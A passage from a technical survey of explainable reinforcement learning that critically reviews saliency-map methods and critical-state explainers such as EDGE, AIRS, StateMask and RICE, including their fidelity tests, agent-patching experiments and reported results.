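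A second test hides the whole frame and then gradually uncovers it, most salient pixels first. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. No method scored best in every setting. When Huber and colleagues hid the frame with random noise and measured how strongly the agent preferred its action, randomly generated maps scored better than all the methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA scored better than the random maps in both games once it also used noise to make its maps, but it then scored about the same as random maps when the test hid the frame in black. So a fidelity score depends partly on whether the method and the test alter the frame in the same way. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the same sensitivity among the problems with such tests in medical imaging.

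*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisionMask, which learns to produce maps instead of trying out fixed blurs. VisionMask is a second network that takes in the frame and outputs one mask for each possible action, while the agent's weights stay fixed. Training rewards a mask if the agent still picks its original action when it sees only the highlighted pixels, and if it has no preference between actions when it sees only the rest. Further terms keep the masks small and smooth, since a mask that covered the whole frame would meet both conditions trivially. An earlier paper, *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also trained a separate model to find a small part of the image that preserves a trained agent's behaviour.

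On Super Mario Bros., the agent chose its original action in 90.8 per cent of frames when it saw only the pixels VisionMask had kept, compared with 80.5 per cent for RISE, a method based on random masks, and 16.9 per cent for both SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues. However, this test fills the hidden pixels with the same constant value that VisionMask used in training, which the results of Huber and colleagues suggest probably gave VisionMask an advantage. On the driving game Enduro, SARFA did slightly better than VisionMask in a test that deletes the most salient pixels first.

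Zuo and colleagues also give some examples that are closer to a causal test. In one, Mario moved left and the mask highlighted two piranha plants. When the researchers painted over one plant, the agent jumped right instead. This is good evidence that those pixels mattered in that frame, but the researchers edited the picture and not the game, and a few examples can't establish a general claim about plants.

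All these tests have no known right answer to check against, because nobody knows independently what a deep network uses. Maier and colleagues have built two software versions of the Atari console that match a reference emulator exactly on 64 games and also allow gradient calculations. Researchers could use them to check whether a gradient-based method correctly identifies which part of the console's program caused a pixel to change. That would test the method on a complex system, but it would not show what a neural network playing the game uses.

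### Training an agent with its own maps

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study trained agents, while *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) uses them during training. Its method, SGQN, is meant for agents that learn to rely on irrelevant background details and fail when the background changes. SGQN adds two steps to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which was SAC in the paper's experiments.

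The first step changes how the critic learns. The program calculates a gradient-based map of the critic's Q-value, keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels (2 per cent in two of the tasks) and blacks out the rest. It then adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss, L_Q:

L = L_Q + λ · E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ m, a))²]

The mask m is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others, E averages over stored experience, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic estimates 10 from the full image and 7 from the masked one, the penalty is 9λ. The critic can reduce the penalty by relying less on the pixels outside the mask.

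In the second step, the program blends the image with a random photograph, and an extra part of the network predicts the original image's map from the blended image. To do this, the network must learn features that identify the important pixels despite the added photograph. Bertoin and colleagues argue that the two steps help each other, since the penalty sharpens the maps and sharper maps are better prediction targets.

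The agents trained on five simulated control tasks with a plain background, then were tested with natural videos behind the robot. In the hard version, the videos also replaced the ground and shadows. The table gives average returns over the five tasks, where the best agents come close to 1,000. SODA and SVEA are earlier methods that also train with blended images but don't use saliency.

| Method | Training background | Easy videos | Hard videos |
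|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC + masking penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC + map prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both steps) | 938 | 906 | 747 |
| SODA | – | 836 | 430 |
| SVEA | – | 836 | 468 |
| SODA + SVEA | – | 801 | 401 |

SGQN has a large lead on the hard videos, and SODA and SVEA took about as long to train, roughly 15 hours per run. But the table doesn't show that the maps have to be right. With map prediction alone, SAC did slightly worse than SODA, which gives the network a different target to predict. The masking penalty might work partly because it forces the critic to cope with missing pixels, regardless of which ones are missing. Bertoin and colleagues argue that the nearly random maps at the start of training do no harm, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. They did not report a run with random masks throughout training,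 which would show how much the choice of pixels helps.

The result also depended partly on human judgement, because Bertoin and colleagues chose how many pixels to keep after a quick look at some masks. On Cartpole with hard videos, keeping 5 per cent of pixels instead of 2 lowered the return from 569 to 457. In a separate test, in which a robot arm puts a peg into a box, SGQN had the best average over three altered scenes, but its score of −72 in one of them was the worst of the four methods.

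In an outside evaluation, *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared eight algorithms on a wider range of tasks and found clearer limits. SGQN performed best in a robot-hand task when they moved the camera a long way. It was ineffective in indoor navigation and weaker in simulated driving, where the agent sees the world in first person. They suggest that SGQN works by separating a visible robot from its background, which doesn't help when the robot isn't in the picture.

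Newer work continues in this direction. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significantly better results than other methods on every task with the hard videos. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maps in pretraining, before the agent has a particular task. It also takes the gradient of a value estimate and keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, so that the network learns features from the regions that matter for how the scene changes. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) shapes an agent's visual attention by comparing experiences according to their return. Outside reinforcement learning for control, *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images, rewarding it for well-aligned saliency maps. After training, foreground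 noise reduced the model's accuracy more than before and background noise reduced it less, which is direct evidence that the model had changed how it used the image.

### Does a better map make a better agent?

Methods such as SGQN don't fit the definition of a trained policy plus a separate explainer. Gajcin and Dusparic class saliency maps as post-hoc, which is right for VisionMask because it leaves the agent unchanged. In SGQN, the map changes the policy during training, and the changed policy then produces a new map. The finished agent also predicts its own map whenever it chooses an action. This keeps the explanation from going out of date, but SGQN can't explain or repair an existing agent without further training. The map is also a training target, so a tidy map is weaker evidence of what the agent uses than it would be for an ordinary agent. Bertoin and colleagues recognise this and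 also check their agents with other saliency methods.

SGQN shows that saliency can help to train a better agent, at least when the robot is visible and only its surroundings change, but not that a more faithful map would help more. The maps in SGQN come from guided backpropagation, which modifies the usual gradient calculation. Huber and colleagues note that some methods of this general type produced maps that hardly depended on what the network had learned in earlier tests on image classifiers. If SGQN's maps have the same weakness, they were useful in training without being very faithful.

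The little direct evidence on whether better saliency maps produce better agents suggests that they don't. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added an attention module to an Atari agent and got saliency maps without lowering its score. A second design gave higher-fidelity maps but scored slightly lower. That comparison changed the network along with the maps, so it doesn't settle the question. A proper test would train the same agent several times with maps of different fidelity, including random ones, and compare the returns. Until someone runs that test, there is no good reason to assume that a better map will produce a better agent.

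## EDGE: finding the decisive moments of a game and patching them

A saliency map shows what influenced a single action, but a developer whose agent keeps losing also wants to know which moments decided the game. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that looks for these moments in recorded games, then used the results to repair the agents. It was an early attempt to use explanations to improve a policy.

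The main experiments used three games that give a reward only at the end. One was Pong, and the other two run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The agents being explained were the Pong player, the runner and the kicker, all already trained.

### From recorded games to important steps

EDGE needs only the states, actions and final reward of each recorded game, not the policy's weights or value function. Guo and colleagues trained the explainer on 21,500 games of Pong, each up to 200 steps long, and on more than 31,000 recordings of each robot game.

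The explainer begins with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. It turns the state and action at each step t into a short list of numbers, hₜ. A second, small network turns the last list into e, a summary of the whole game.

Next comes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs. It treats the unknown outputs as random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel, k, sets how strongly any two of them are correlated. In its simplest form, EDGE's kernel is exp(−½ × distance²). Two inputs at a distance of 0.5 then have a correlation of 0.88, and two at a distance of 3 have a correlation of only 0.01. EDGE adds up two such processes, one that compares steps and one that compares whole games:

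covariance = αₜ² · k(h, h′) + αₑ² · k(e, e′)

The two α's are learned weights. The result is one number per step, fₜ, which tends to be similar for steps that look alike or come from similar games. An exact calculation for Pong would need a matrix with 4.3 million rows, one for every step of every game, so EDGE approximates it with 100 representative points (600 for the robot games).

Finally, a linear model predicts the reward y from these numbers:

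y ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weight wₜ is the importance of step t. When the result is a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each outcome and converts the two sums into probabilities.

The explanation is global because each step number has the same weight in every game. Step 60 gets the same weight whether the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle or is flying away from it. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the globally important ones. They also tried calculating new weights for each game, but the supplement to *EDGE* reports slightly lower fidelity for that version.

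EDGE predicted the results of unseen matches with at least 99 per cent accuracy in all three games. This is weaker evidence for its explanations than it seems, because a model can predict a result from moments when the agent can no longer change it. For example, the last frames of a lost Pong match show the ball going past the paddle. In one lost match, EDGE gave the most weight to the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent was out of position, but the mistake that put it there may have come earlier.

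### The fidelity score

To find out whether the highlighted steps really affect the result, Guo and colleagues interfere with the game. They take the steps that the explainer ranks highest and pick the longest unbroken stretch among them. They replay the recorded actions up to the start of this stretch, substitute random actions until its end, and let the agent finish the game with its own policy. The score compares the length of the stretch with the change in the final reward:

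fidelity score = log(l / T) − log(d / d_max)

Here l is the length of the stretch, T the length of the game, d the size of the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. A low score is good because it means a short stretch had a large effect.

Suppose the stretch lasts 20 steps in a game of 200, and the random actions cause 80 per cent of the maximum change. In games that can only be won or lost, this would mean reversing the result in 80 games out of 100. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.1) − log(0.8) = −2.30 + 0.22 = −2.08. If the same stretch caused only 10 per cent of the maximum change, the score would be 0.

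The score depends only on the ratio between the two fractions, which is 0.125 in the first case. A stretch of 2 steps that causes 8 per cent of the maximum change has the same ratio and also scores −2.08, although a developer would probably care much more about the stretch that decides most games. The sign of the score also differs between papers. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reversed it so that a higher score is better, and *RICE* (Cheng and colleagues) kept the reversed version, which would give the example a score of +2.08.

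EDGE had higher fidelity than the four other methods in all three games. Those methods were Rudder, which divides the final reward among the steps; saliency methods applied to a network that predicts the reward; a network with attention; and Rationale Net, which selects part of a sequence and bases its prediction on that part. Guo and colleagues did not compare EDGE with randomly chosen stretches. Random actions can ruin a game at many points, so we can't tell from these scores how much better EDGE is than chance.

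They also tested whether the important steps carry over to new games, by forcing the agent to act randomly at the 30 step numbers EDGE ranked highest. The Pong agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for the other explainers. A much simpler rule did almost as well, lowering the win rate by 62 points. It picks the steps with the largest gap in probability between the policy's most likely and least likely actions. This rule needs the policy's action probabilities, which EDGE does not need.

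A small user study with 30 participants had mixed results. Of the 15 who saw EDGE's explanations, 11 could tell a well-trained runner from one that had adapted too closely to a single opponent, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues. But when all 30 compared the two kinds of explanation, 21 found EDGE's more useful for understanding why an agent had won or lost.

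### Repairing the agent with a look-up table

To patch an agent, EDGE starts from games the agent lost. It picks out the five most important consecutive steps of each game, then replays the game ten times with random actions at those steps. Whenever a replay ends in a win, EDGE stores the states and the random actions in a look-up table. The patched agent checks the table at every step. If its current state is there, it takes the stored action. Otherwise it follows its old policy, whose weights never change.

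Guo and colleagues played 500 games with each patched agent and ran every experiment three times. The table gives the average change in win rate, in percentage points.

| Explainer that chose the steps | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder | +1.89 | +1.76 | +0.96 |
| Saliency | −1.13 | +0.92 | +1.17 |
| Attention | −0.58 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Rationale Net | −3.66 | +1.68 | +1.21 |
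| EDGE | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |

In Pong, EDGE's patch won the agent about 14 more games out of 500, while the patches based on three of the four other explainers made the agent worse. EDGE's patch was significantly better than all four others only in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Pong, its lead over Rudder could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and in Kick-And-Defend it tied with Rationale Net.

One of the Pong figures is also doubtful. Guo and colleagues report that the saliency method changed the win rate by −1.13. This contradicts their supplement, where they write that the method found no winning actions in Pong, which left its look-up table empty and its results at zero. If the table was empty, the win rate moved by more than a point without any patch, and a gain of 2.75 looks less impressive.

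The explanation may not account for all of the gain. Random search contributes to every row, since even a poorly chosen stretch may contain an action that turns a loss into a win. Guo and colleagues did not measure this contribution by patching randomly chosen steps as a control. The nearest substitute is a comparison with the other explainers. The best of them achieved 69 per cent of EDGE's gain in Pong, 60 per cent in You-Shall-Not-Pass and all of it in Kick-And-Defend, so choosing the steps with EDGE rather than another explainer accounts for at most about one extra win per hundred games.

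### Why the table generalises poorly

Unlike a neural network, the table works only in states almost identical to a stored one. The robots' observations consist of 380 numbers. Guo and colleagues treat two observations as the same state if the differences between these numbers add up to less than 0.0001, an average of less than a millionth per number. The agent meets such a state again only because its games start in similar ways and it follows the same policy each time. A new opponent could make the whole table useless.

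The stored actions are also weakly tested. Pong has six possible actions, so a stretch of five steps allows 7,776 sequences, of which the search tries at most ten. An action enters the table after a single win, even if the agent won because of what happened later. Nothing checks what the action does in games the agent would have won anyway. Suppose a stored state occurs in ten games, of which the old policy wins eight. If the new action turns both losses into wins but three of the wins into losses, the patched agent wins only seven.

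Guo and colleagues saw signs of this when they increased the number of replays per lost game. The gain in Pong rose from 2.75 points with 10 replays to 4.84 with 20, then fell to 0.80 with 30. They explain that a larger table corrects more losses but also changes more actions in games that were going well. To limit this, they let the agent use the table with a probability of only 0.14, the share of all games in which it met a stored state and lost. This precaution halved the damage from Rationale Net's patch, to −1.77 points, but also halved EDGE's gain, to +1.28.

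EDGE also tried training the network to imitate the stored actions. This rarely worked, because the network often forgot what it had already learned.

The strongest evidence against the table comes from a later attempt to repeat the result. Cheng and colleagues, including three of EDGE's four authors, applied the same patching method to the two robot games. In Kick-And-Defend, it brought no gain with any of four explainers. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it brought no gain with EDGE, where the original experiment had found a gain of 2.91 points. The most it gained there with another explainer was 0.75 points. Cheng and colleagues blame the fixed table and propose further training from the critical steps instead. They also criticise EDGE for low fidelity in long games.

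### Hiding a distracting opponent

The largest improvement that Guo and colleagues report came from changing what the agent sees. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the runner faced a blocker that another algorithm had trained to exploit its weaknesses. The blocker deliberately falls to the ground, and the strange sight makes the runner fall too. EDGE gave these moments the highest weights in games the runner lost and lower weights in games it won. Guo and colleagues therefore guessed that the runner would do better if it couldn't see the blocker at those steps, and hiding the blocker raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points.

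The same repair raised the win rate by about 25 points when Attention or Rationale Net chose the steps, by 13 with the saliency methods and by 9 with Rudder. The choice of steps seems to matter much more here than in the patching experiment. The repair probably works better because it doesn't have to discover new actions. The runner can already run, and the repair removes the input that disrupts its running.

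Guo and colleagues did not compare this repair with hiding the blocker throughout the game, which would need no explanation, or with hiding it at randomly chosen steps. EDGE supplied only the time steps for the repair. People had to watch the highlighted moments, form a theory about the cause and know which of the runner's inputs described its opponent.

### AIRS: different weights for each episode

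Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, apply the same idea to security tasks, such as simulated driving and attacks on computer networks. They object that EDGE's global weights are too general to show why one particular run failed. AIRS also uses a recurrent network to encode each step, as xₜ, but a second network, θ, then calculates the weights separately for every episode:

r ≈ θ(x₀)·g(x₀) + … + θ(x_T)·g(x_T) + b

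Here r is the final reward, g is another network that reduces each step to a number, and b is a constant. An extra training term keeps explanations similar for similar episodes.

Yu and colleagues also measure fidelity against a random baseline. They divide the change in reward caused by random actions at the selected steps by the change caused by random actions at randomly selected steps, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. AIRS scored highest in every task, but in the two tasks where Yu and colleagues tried longer stretches, all the methods eventually fell below 1. In the driving task, this happened when the stretch covered 30 per cent of the episode.

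The repairs made with AIRS show that an important step is not necessarily a mistake. In a cryptocurrency mining task, the researchers took the five states that AIRS selected most often and made the agent choose a different action at random in each. The reward rose for two states and fell for three, so they kept only the two helpful patches. In the driving task, they retrained the agent on the steps that AIRS had selected, and its success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent. They do not report results for the same amount of retraining on random steps.

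The most convincing case concerns a fault in the reward. In CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of network attacks, AIRS identified a decisive step in the middle of a failed run. When Yu and colleagues replaced the action there with a random one, the agent went on to take over the whole network. In the original run it had kept attacking machines it already controlled. They traced this to two errors in the simulator, which rewarded such attacks and did not subtract a penalty for time. Microsoft acknowledged both errors. After Yu and colleagues corrected them and trained new agents, the success rate rose from 89.3 to 99.7 per cent in one type of network and from 80.5 to 92.5 per cent in another. Adding the time penalty alone produced nearly all of the gain, with success rates of 99.3 and 92.1 per cent. An explanation had also helped people find the missing penalty in Ms. Pac-Man, but in this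 case they also fixed the reward and measured the result.

### Deep State Identifier: critical moments from video

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) doesn't use the agent's actions either. Its Deep State Identifier learns from video frames and returns. One network predicts the return of an episode, and another gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the second network to keep few frames, to keep enough of them to predict the return, and to leave out only frames that are useless for the prediction. VisionMask applies much the same idea to the pixels of a single frame.

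Liu and colleagues repeated EDGE's attack on Pong, with random actions at the 30 highest-ranked moments. The win rate fell by 78 points, and by 86 when the detector's training videos came from several different policies. Attacking 30 randomly chosen moments lowered it by about 55 points, so EDGE's drop of 65 points is probably much closer to chance than the comparison with other explainers suggests. A detector trained on one policy's videos did much worse than chance on a policy trained with a different random seed, with a drop of 31 points against 63 for random moments.

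They then used the detector to train an agent for the Atari game Seaquest with DQN, an algorithm in which a network learns Q-values. The version they used updates each Q-value towards the rewards of the next n steps plus an estimate of what follows:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a)

The value of n is usually fixed, but Liu and colleagues set it to the distance to the most critical state within the next five steps, so that credit for later rewards reaches earlier actions faster. The average return was 4,147, compared with 1,987 when n was fixed at 5.

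This experiment included a random control, in which n varied at random between 1 and 5. The return was 3,250, so 58 per cent of the improvement required no knowledge of critical states. A search for the best fixed n reached 3,937, about 210 below the detector's result. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either result (378 with the detector and 459 with the search).

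## StateMask: learning which moments do not matter

EDGE looks for steps that predict a game's result, and these may include steps where the agent can no longer affect that result. StateMask instead replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, and counts a step as critical if random actions there change the agent's return. Cheng and colleagues explain the idea with Pong. While the ball is flying towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random for several steps without affecting the game. When the ball is about to reach the agent's own paddle, random moves will probably lose the point.

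### How the mask learns

StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to find the steps where random actions do no harm. At each step the mask receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. The target agent's action is used if the output is 0 and replaced with a random action if it is 1. The mask is a reinforcement learning agent, and the target agent, whose weights stay fixed, is part of its environment. The method needs only the target agent's actions, not its weights or value estimates.

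After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there. Unlike EDGE's global weights, this score depends on the state, so it can be high whenever the ball is near the paddle.

The training objective is to

minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the expected return, π̄ is the target agent and π is the masked agent, meaning the same agent with some of its actions randomised. Suppose the target agent has an expected return of 0.8. If the mask randomises actions only while the ball is flying away, the masked agent also gets about 0.8 and the gap is close to zero. If the mask also randomises actions as the ball arrives, the return might fall to 0.3, a gap of 0.5.

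A mask that always outputs 0 would meet this objective perfectly, since it changes nothing, but it would label every state critical. Cheng and colleagues therefore require a minimum average share of randomised steps, which in practice they replace with a bonus for randomising. They set the bonus to zero in five of their ten games, so nothing rewarded the mask for randomising more. When they varied the bonus in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, the fidelity scores changed little.

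The absolute value in the objective causes another problem. A simple program could raise the masked agent's return whenever it is below the target agent's and lower it whenever it is above, but the return might then swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues instead derive a condition for each update:

η(π_old) ≤ η(π_new) ≤ 2η(π̄) − η(π_old)

If the target agent gets 0.8 and the masked agent gets 0.5, the masked agent's new return must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This keeps it within 0.3 of the target agent's return, so the gap can't grow. The program has to estimate the new return before each update. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the program keeps each update small, as PPO does. If the return goes too far above the upper limit, an automatically adjusted weight reverses the direction of training.

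The proof applies to an idealised version of this procedure, and only while the masked agent is no better than the target agent. If the return overshoots to 1.0, the next update would have to produce a return of at least 1.0 and at most 0.6, which is impossible. In the experiments, the gap still shrank steadily in all ten games until it levelled off.

*StateMask* trains the mask to match the target agent's return, not to maximise it. When a weak agent makes a mistake, a random action may do better, so a mask trained to maximise return would randomise that step and label it unimportant. Cheng and colleagues found that such a mask had lower fidelity on weak agents, although *RICE* later adopted a simplified mask of this kind.

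Matching the return only partly solves this problem. Suppose a random action would raise the return by 0.2 at one step and lower it by 0.2 at another. The mask can randomise both without changing the total, so two decisive steps look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Reading importance from the value function

If an agent has learned Q-values, a developer can estimate importance without training a mask. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used this approach to make short video summaries of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Their program picks the states with the highest importance

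I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

and shows each one with the steps around it. Saulières traces this notion of importance to work by Clouse in 1996, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the highest, instead of the lowest. If three of a state's four actions win (a value of 1) and one loses (a value of 0), HIGHLIGHTS gives the state an importance of 1. It gives the same importance to a state where only one of the four actions wins. Subtracting the average gives 0.25 for the first state and 0.75 for the second, which is the chance that a random action loses. Amir and Amir recognise that the HIGHLIGHTS formula may not suit tasks with many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

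*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar measure, the lazy gap, which is the highest Q-value minus the average under a default policy. If the default policy acts at random, this is the same difference that Huang and colleagues use. Jacq and colleagues train a new agent that can hand any step over to the default policy and is penalized whenever it chooses an action itself. The best strategy is to take control only where the lazy gap is larger than the penalty. In Breakout, their agent took control just before it had to hit the ball. The penalty shapes the policy during training, so this isn't a post-hoc explanation, but a developer can also calculate the lazy gap for an existing agent.

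Cheng and colleagues argue that value networks typically give similar outputs for consecutive states, which makes it hard to tell which step mattered. For example, if an agent is certain to win, with γ = 0.99 and no rewards before the end, V changes by only about 1 per cent from one step to the next. The gaps between Q-values measure how much return the agent loses by taking one wrong action and then playing normally. In Pong, the agent can often correct a single wrong move at the next step, so small errors in the Q-values may be larger than the differences between states. The mask randomises many steps in the same game, so its training also reflects the combined effect of several wrong moves.

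The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues describe the mask as approximating the Q-value of the agent's own action minus the average over all actions. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this difference equals the lazy gap with a random default policy. The main difference between the approaches is that the mask is trained using random actions in the game and doesn't need an accurate value network.

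The experiments in *StateMask* use the lazy gap as one baseline. Another baseline, Value-max, is meant to represent HIGHLIGHTS and the method of Huang and colleagues, but it ranks states by V(s) alone. V(s) measures how well the game is going, not how much the next action matters, so it can be high throughout a game that is already won. The results therefore don't show whether StateMask is better than the actual HIGHLIGHTS formula.

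### Tests of the explanations

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask in ten environments: Pong, the two robot games from EDGE, the balancing tasks CartPole and Pendulum, StarCraft II, three board games (Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough) and the card game DouDizhu. The masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17 per cent on average and by at most 14.98 per cent, in DouDizhu. The training therefore largely met its objective. But a mask that never randomised anything would produce no difference, so these figures mean little without the share of randomised steps, which Cheng and colleagues plot only for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

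The fidelity scores are better evidence. StateMask scored higher than EDGE, Value-max and the lazy gap in all ten games, with a particularly clear lead over EDGE in DouDizhu and StarCraft II. However, the fidelity test probably favours StateMask, because it replaces actions with random ones, just as the mask's training did. The test also did not include a comparison with randomly chosen steps.

The individual explanations suggest that the mask identifies when an agent can no longer affect the result. In Kick-And-Defend, it marked the moment of the shot as critical and the ball's flight as unimportant. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, it gave high importance to the first steps, when the agent was setting up its economy and buildings. It gave low importance to the last steps, when the enemy army was gone and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings automatically.

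Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend with each method's critical steps highlighted, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. For a near-optimal agent, 71 per cent chose StateMask, and for a weaker agent, 59 per cent did. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, not fidelity. The participants could guess that the shot usually decides a penalty, but they couldn't know which steps decided this agent's results. If a kicker often failed because it stumbled in the run-up, an explainer that always highlighted the shot would be wrong, but most people would still think it was right.

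In Amir and Amir's first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two Ms. Pac-Man agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better agent. They chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. The advantage was clearest when they compared a moderately trained agent with a well-trained one, but HIGHLIGHTS did not make them more confident in that comparison. People's feeling that they understand an agent is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped them.

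### Retraining from critical states

Cheng and colleagues repair an agent with further training instead of EDGE's look-up table. They find the most critical stretch of steps in each recorded game, replay the game up to the start of that stretch, and let the agent continue training from there until the game ends. This changes the network's weights, so the agent can apply what it learns to similar states.

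They also used the explanations to attack the agents, by forcing random actions at the most critical 10 per cent of steps. The table compares the two uses by the change in win rate, in percentage points, averaged over three runs of 500 games.

| Game | Attack with StateMask | Attack with best other method | Retraining with StateMask | Retraining with best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.90 | −63.04 (EDGE) | +1.87 | +1.47 (lazy gap) |
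| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.93 | −28.87 (lazy gap) | +2.42 | +1.07 (Value-max) |
| Connect 4 | −35.37 | −33.33 (EDGE) | +2.40 | +2.00 (EDGE) |
| DouDizhu | −29.94 | −25.20 (lazy gap) | +0.47 | +0.20 (lazy gap) |
| StarCraft II | −83.00 | −77.33 (Value-max) | – | – |

The StarCraft II agent was already nearly optimal, so Cheng and colleagues did not retrain it. In the other four games, retraining with StateMask helped the agents win between two and twelve more matches out of 500. StateMask led the best other method by at most 1.35 points.

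Weaker agents improved much more. Retraining with StateMask raised the win rate of a half-trained Pong agent by 13.60 points and that of a half-trained Breakthrough agent by 69.00 points. But in Breakthrough, retraining with the other three methods raised the win rate by 65.80 to 68.80 points, so the choice of explainer hardly mattered. A half-trained agent still has a lot to learn and might have improved just as much with ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, nor did they retrain agents from randomly chosen states.

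*RICE* later compared this kind of retraining with ordinary training on eight tasks, using the simplified mask to choose the states. Retraining only from critical states made two of the eight agents worse. The score of a simulated driver fell from 10.30 to 7.62, and that of an agent defending a computer network fell from −23.64 to −26.98. In five of the eight tasks, continuing to train with PPO gave a better average result than retraining from critical states. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, since the agent no longer practises from the normal starting states. The small gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that critical states are good places to resume training.

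### Why it is easier to disturb an agent than to repair it

The losses of 30 to 85 points from attacks were much larger than the gains of less than 3 from retraining, partly because the agents were already good. The Pong agent won about 91 per cent of its rounds before any changes, so an attack could lower its win rate by up to 91 points, but retraining could raise it by only 9. Retraining still achieved only about a fifth of that possible gain.

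A more basic reason is that once an explainer has identified the decisive move, an attacker can easily find a wrong action, but anyone repairing the agent's play still has to search for the right one. In Connect 4, a player chooses among seven columns. Suppose only one column avoids defeat. If the agent would have chosen it, switching to any other column loses the game. If the agent would have chosen a losing column, a random switch to another column finds the right one only one time in six.

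Cheng and colleagues describe a lost Connect 4 game in which the mask identified the agent's second-to-last move as important. The agent had dropped its token into the seventh column, after which every possible move lost. Dropping it into the second column would have given the agent a chance to win. The mask located the mistake, but the researchers had to study the board to find the better move.

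The repairs with AIRS showed that an important step isn't necessarily a mistake. A strong agent's critical states may be the ones where it plays well. Cheng and colleagues point out in *RICE* that an agent may already have learned the best action for a critical state, in which case more practice there brings little benefit. Huang and colleagues note that a policy may also correctly treat a state as critical but choose the wrong action. They suggest showing people both the state and the action, so that someone who knows the task can spot the error.

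The critical stretch may also begin too late, as it may have in the lost Pong match that EDGE explained. If training starts at that stretch, the agent never practises the earlier moves that put it out of position.

Cheng and colleagues also name several practical limits. Random actions may be too dangerous in a real car or hospital, so the method needs a simulator. A set of important states may not be the best explanation for people, so the researchers hope to turn such states into strategies that people can understand. They also want to make retraining more efficient and help retrained agents cope with new situations. Masks can also take a lot of training. The one for StarCraft II took 80 million steps, and a retrained agent would need a new one.

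## RICE: restarting training from critical states, and a test against random ones

Training an agent only from critical states can make it worse, as happened with the simulated driver and the network defender. RICE, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, restarts training from critical states but also has the agent practise from its normal starting point and gives it a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. They also ran the whole method with randomly chosen states in place of the critical ones. This comparison, which most earlier studies lacked, shows how much of an agent's improvement depends on the explanation.

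### A simpler mask

The mask in *StateMask* learns to keep the masked agent's return equal to the target agent's. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues instead train the mask to get the highest return it can, with a bonus for every action it randomises:

R′ = R + α · m

Here R is the ordinary reward for a step, m is 1 if the mask randomises the action and 0 if it leaves the action alone, and α is a small number. Suppose α is 0.01. If a random action would lower the expected return by 0.3, the mask earns more reward by leaving the agent's action alone. If a random action would make no difference to the return, the mask earns more by randomising and collecting the 0.01 bonus. As in *StateMask*, the bonus is meant to rule out a mask that never randomises.

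Standard PPO can train this mask, while the original needed a special procedure to stop the return from swinging back and forth. Training took 16.8 per cent less time on average across eight tasks, and about 25 hours instead of 30 for the simulated driver. The two masks had similar fidelity scores, and both scored higher than randomly chosen steps in every task.

The new objective can replace the old one only if the masked agent never does better than the target agent. In that case the highest return the mask can reach is the target agent's own, so maximising the return amounts to matching it. The proof starts from this equation:

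η(masked) − η(target) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[(1 − ξ(s)) · A(s, random)]

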